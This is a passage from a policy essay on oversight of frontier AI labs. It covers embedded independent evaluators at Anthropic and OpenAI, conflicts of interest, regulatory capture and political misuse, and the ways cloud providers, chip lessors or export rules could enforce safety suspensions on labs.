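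In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, which would rule out Amazon and Google because both own stakes in Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic on employee-level access.

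Funding varies between evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it was talking to would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing other significant business between evaluators and labs. A consultant that could lose a large contract has much the same conflict of interest as a cloud provider.

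The labs also have some control over what the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the whole text.

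Reuters also reports that the labs discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but DeAngelo's reasoning about auditors suggests that an evaluator that depended on a single lab would find it harder to stand up to that lab. A regulator could reduce this problem by paying evaluators to move between labs, with a gap between assignments.

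Team size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team could investigate one incident thoroughly, but it might miss a breach in a part of the company it had no time to visit.

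A lab can also carry on after evaluators find a serious problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have no influence on a lab's decisions. A cloud contract could give the findings influence by making the delivery of new machines depend on them.

### What each remedy would offset

The remedies deal with different parts of a provider's incentives, so each leaves something for the others to do.

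| Remedy | Incentive it offsets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failing to act | Lost sales and share value, even if the breach was harmless | The hope that nobody will notice |
| Liability for accidents | Indifference to damage that other people suffer | Little reason to act over a late report or a harmless breach |
| Public order | Fear of acting alone or breaching a contract, and the temptation to excuse a good customer | Reasons to obey slowly or withhold information |
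| Independent verification | The lab's and the provider's interest in not finding a breach | Nobody has to act on the findings |

Verification is the most useful starting point, because a regulator needs reliable information to give a sensible order. But the American schemes go little further than the audit. Even a damning report about OpenAI would leave Microsoft with the same financial reasons to keep serving it, unless someone with legal authority told Microsoft to stop.

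### Weak, captured or political regulators

Regulators may not know enough to make these decisions. Illinois has given much of the work to its emergency management agency, which presumably knows more about responding to disasters than about training AI models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience. A regulator could borrow specialists from groups like METR, but it would have to compete with the labs for them.

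Regulators can also come to serve the industry they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI experts may move between labs, auditors and government, and an official who hopes to work at OpenAI may not want to suspend it. California's SB 813 requires the state to consult engineers from competing AI companies about its standards. The state needs their knowledge, but the engineers have an interest in tests their employers can pass. Cloud providers would also lobby against a suspension, since they would lose so much from it.

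Even with these dangers, a regulator is no worse than the provider, because it doesn't own a quarter of the lab and the law can require it to publish its reasons. But the dangers are serious enough to justify assigning auditors at random, making officials and auditors wait before joining a lab, and giving whistleblowers some protection. The Illinois law protects whistleblowers who are lab employees assessing or managing the most serious risks.

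Political misuse is harder to prevent. The Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic, which courts have disagreed about, may be an example. An administration that could also order every cloud provider to cut Anthropic off would have much more power to punish the company. The courts were still considering the label about seven months after the dispute reached a crisis, and a lab without computing power might not survive that long.

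The power should therefore belong to an agency whose leaders the president can't easily dismiss, and the agency should have to show evidence of a specific violation. Any suspension longer than a few days could require a judge's approval. This would slow enforcement, and the delay might do harm if the danger was real. That risk still seems acceptable, because a law could let the agency act alone for the first few days of an emergency.

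### Moving out of reach

Strict duties on cloud providers would give labs another reason to use their own computers. Anthropic is already leasing chips directly, and it could expand those arrangements before a new law took effect. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and count a company's internal computing as part of the system they want to regulate, so that a lab can't escape by becoming its own supplier. But a lab can hardly be trusted to suspend itself, and neither can Google when it trains Gemini in its own data centres.

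A public order could still reach these companies if the law also covered chip lessors, the owners of data centre buildings and perhaps electricity suppliers. None of them would need to understand AI to disconnect a site. But the sanction would be crude, because cutting a building's power could also stop software that hospitals or banks run there.

Labs could also move to smaller providers or to countries with weaker rules. A law could cover small American providers by basing the duty on a lab's total computing use instead of the provider's size. Heim and colleagues think oversight will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

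American control over advanced chips might help until then. The November 2026 rule on remote access already requires licences for some foreign data centres based on who their customers are. The US could add a condition that anyone running such chips abroad must obey a safety suspension, but this might require new legislation, and other governments would probably object.

Moving would take time, so a lab could avoid a duty it had expected for two years much more easily than an order that arrived halfway through a training run.
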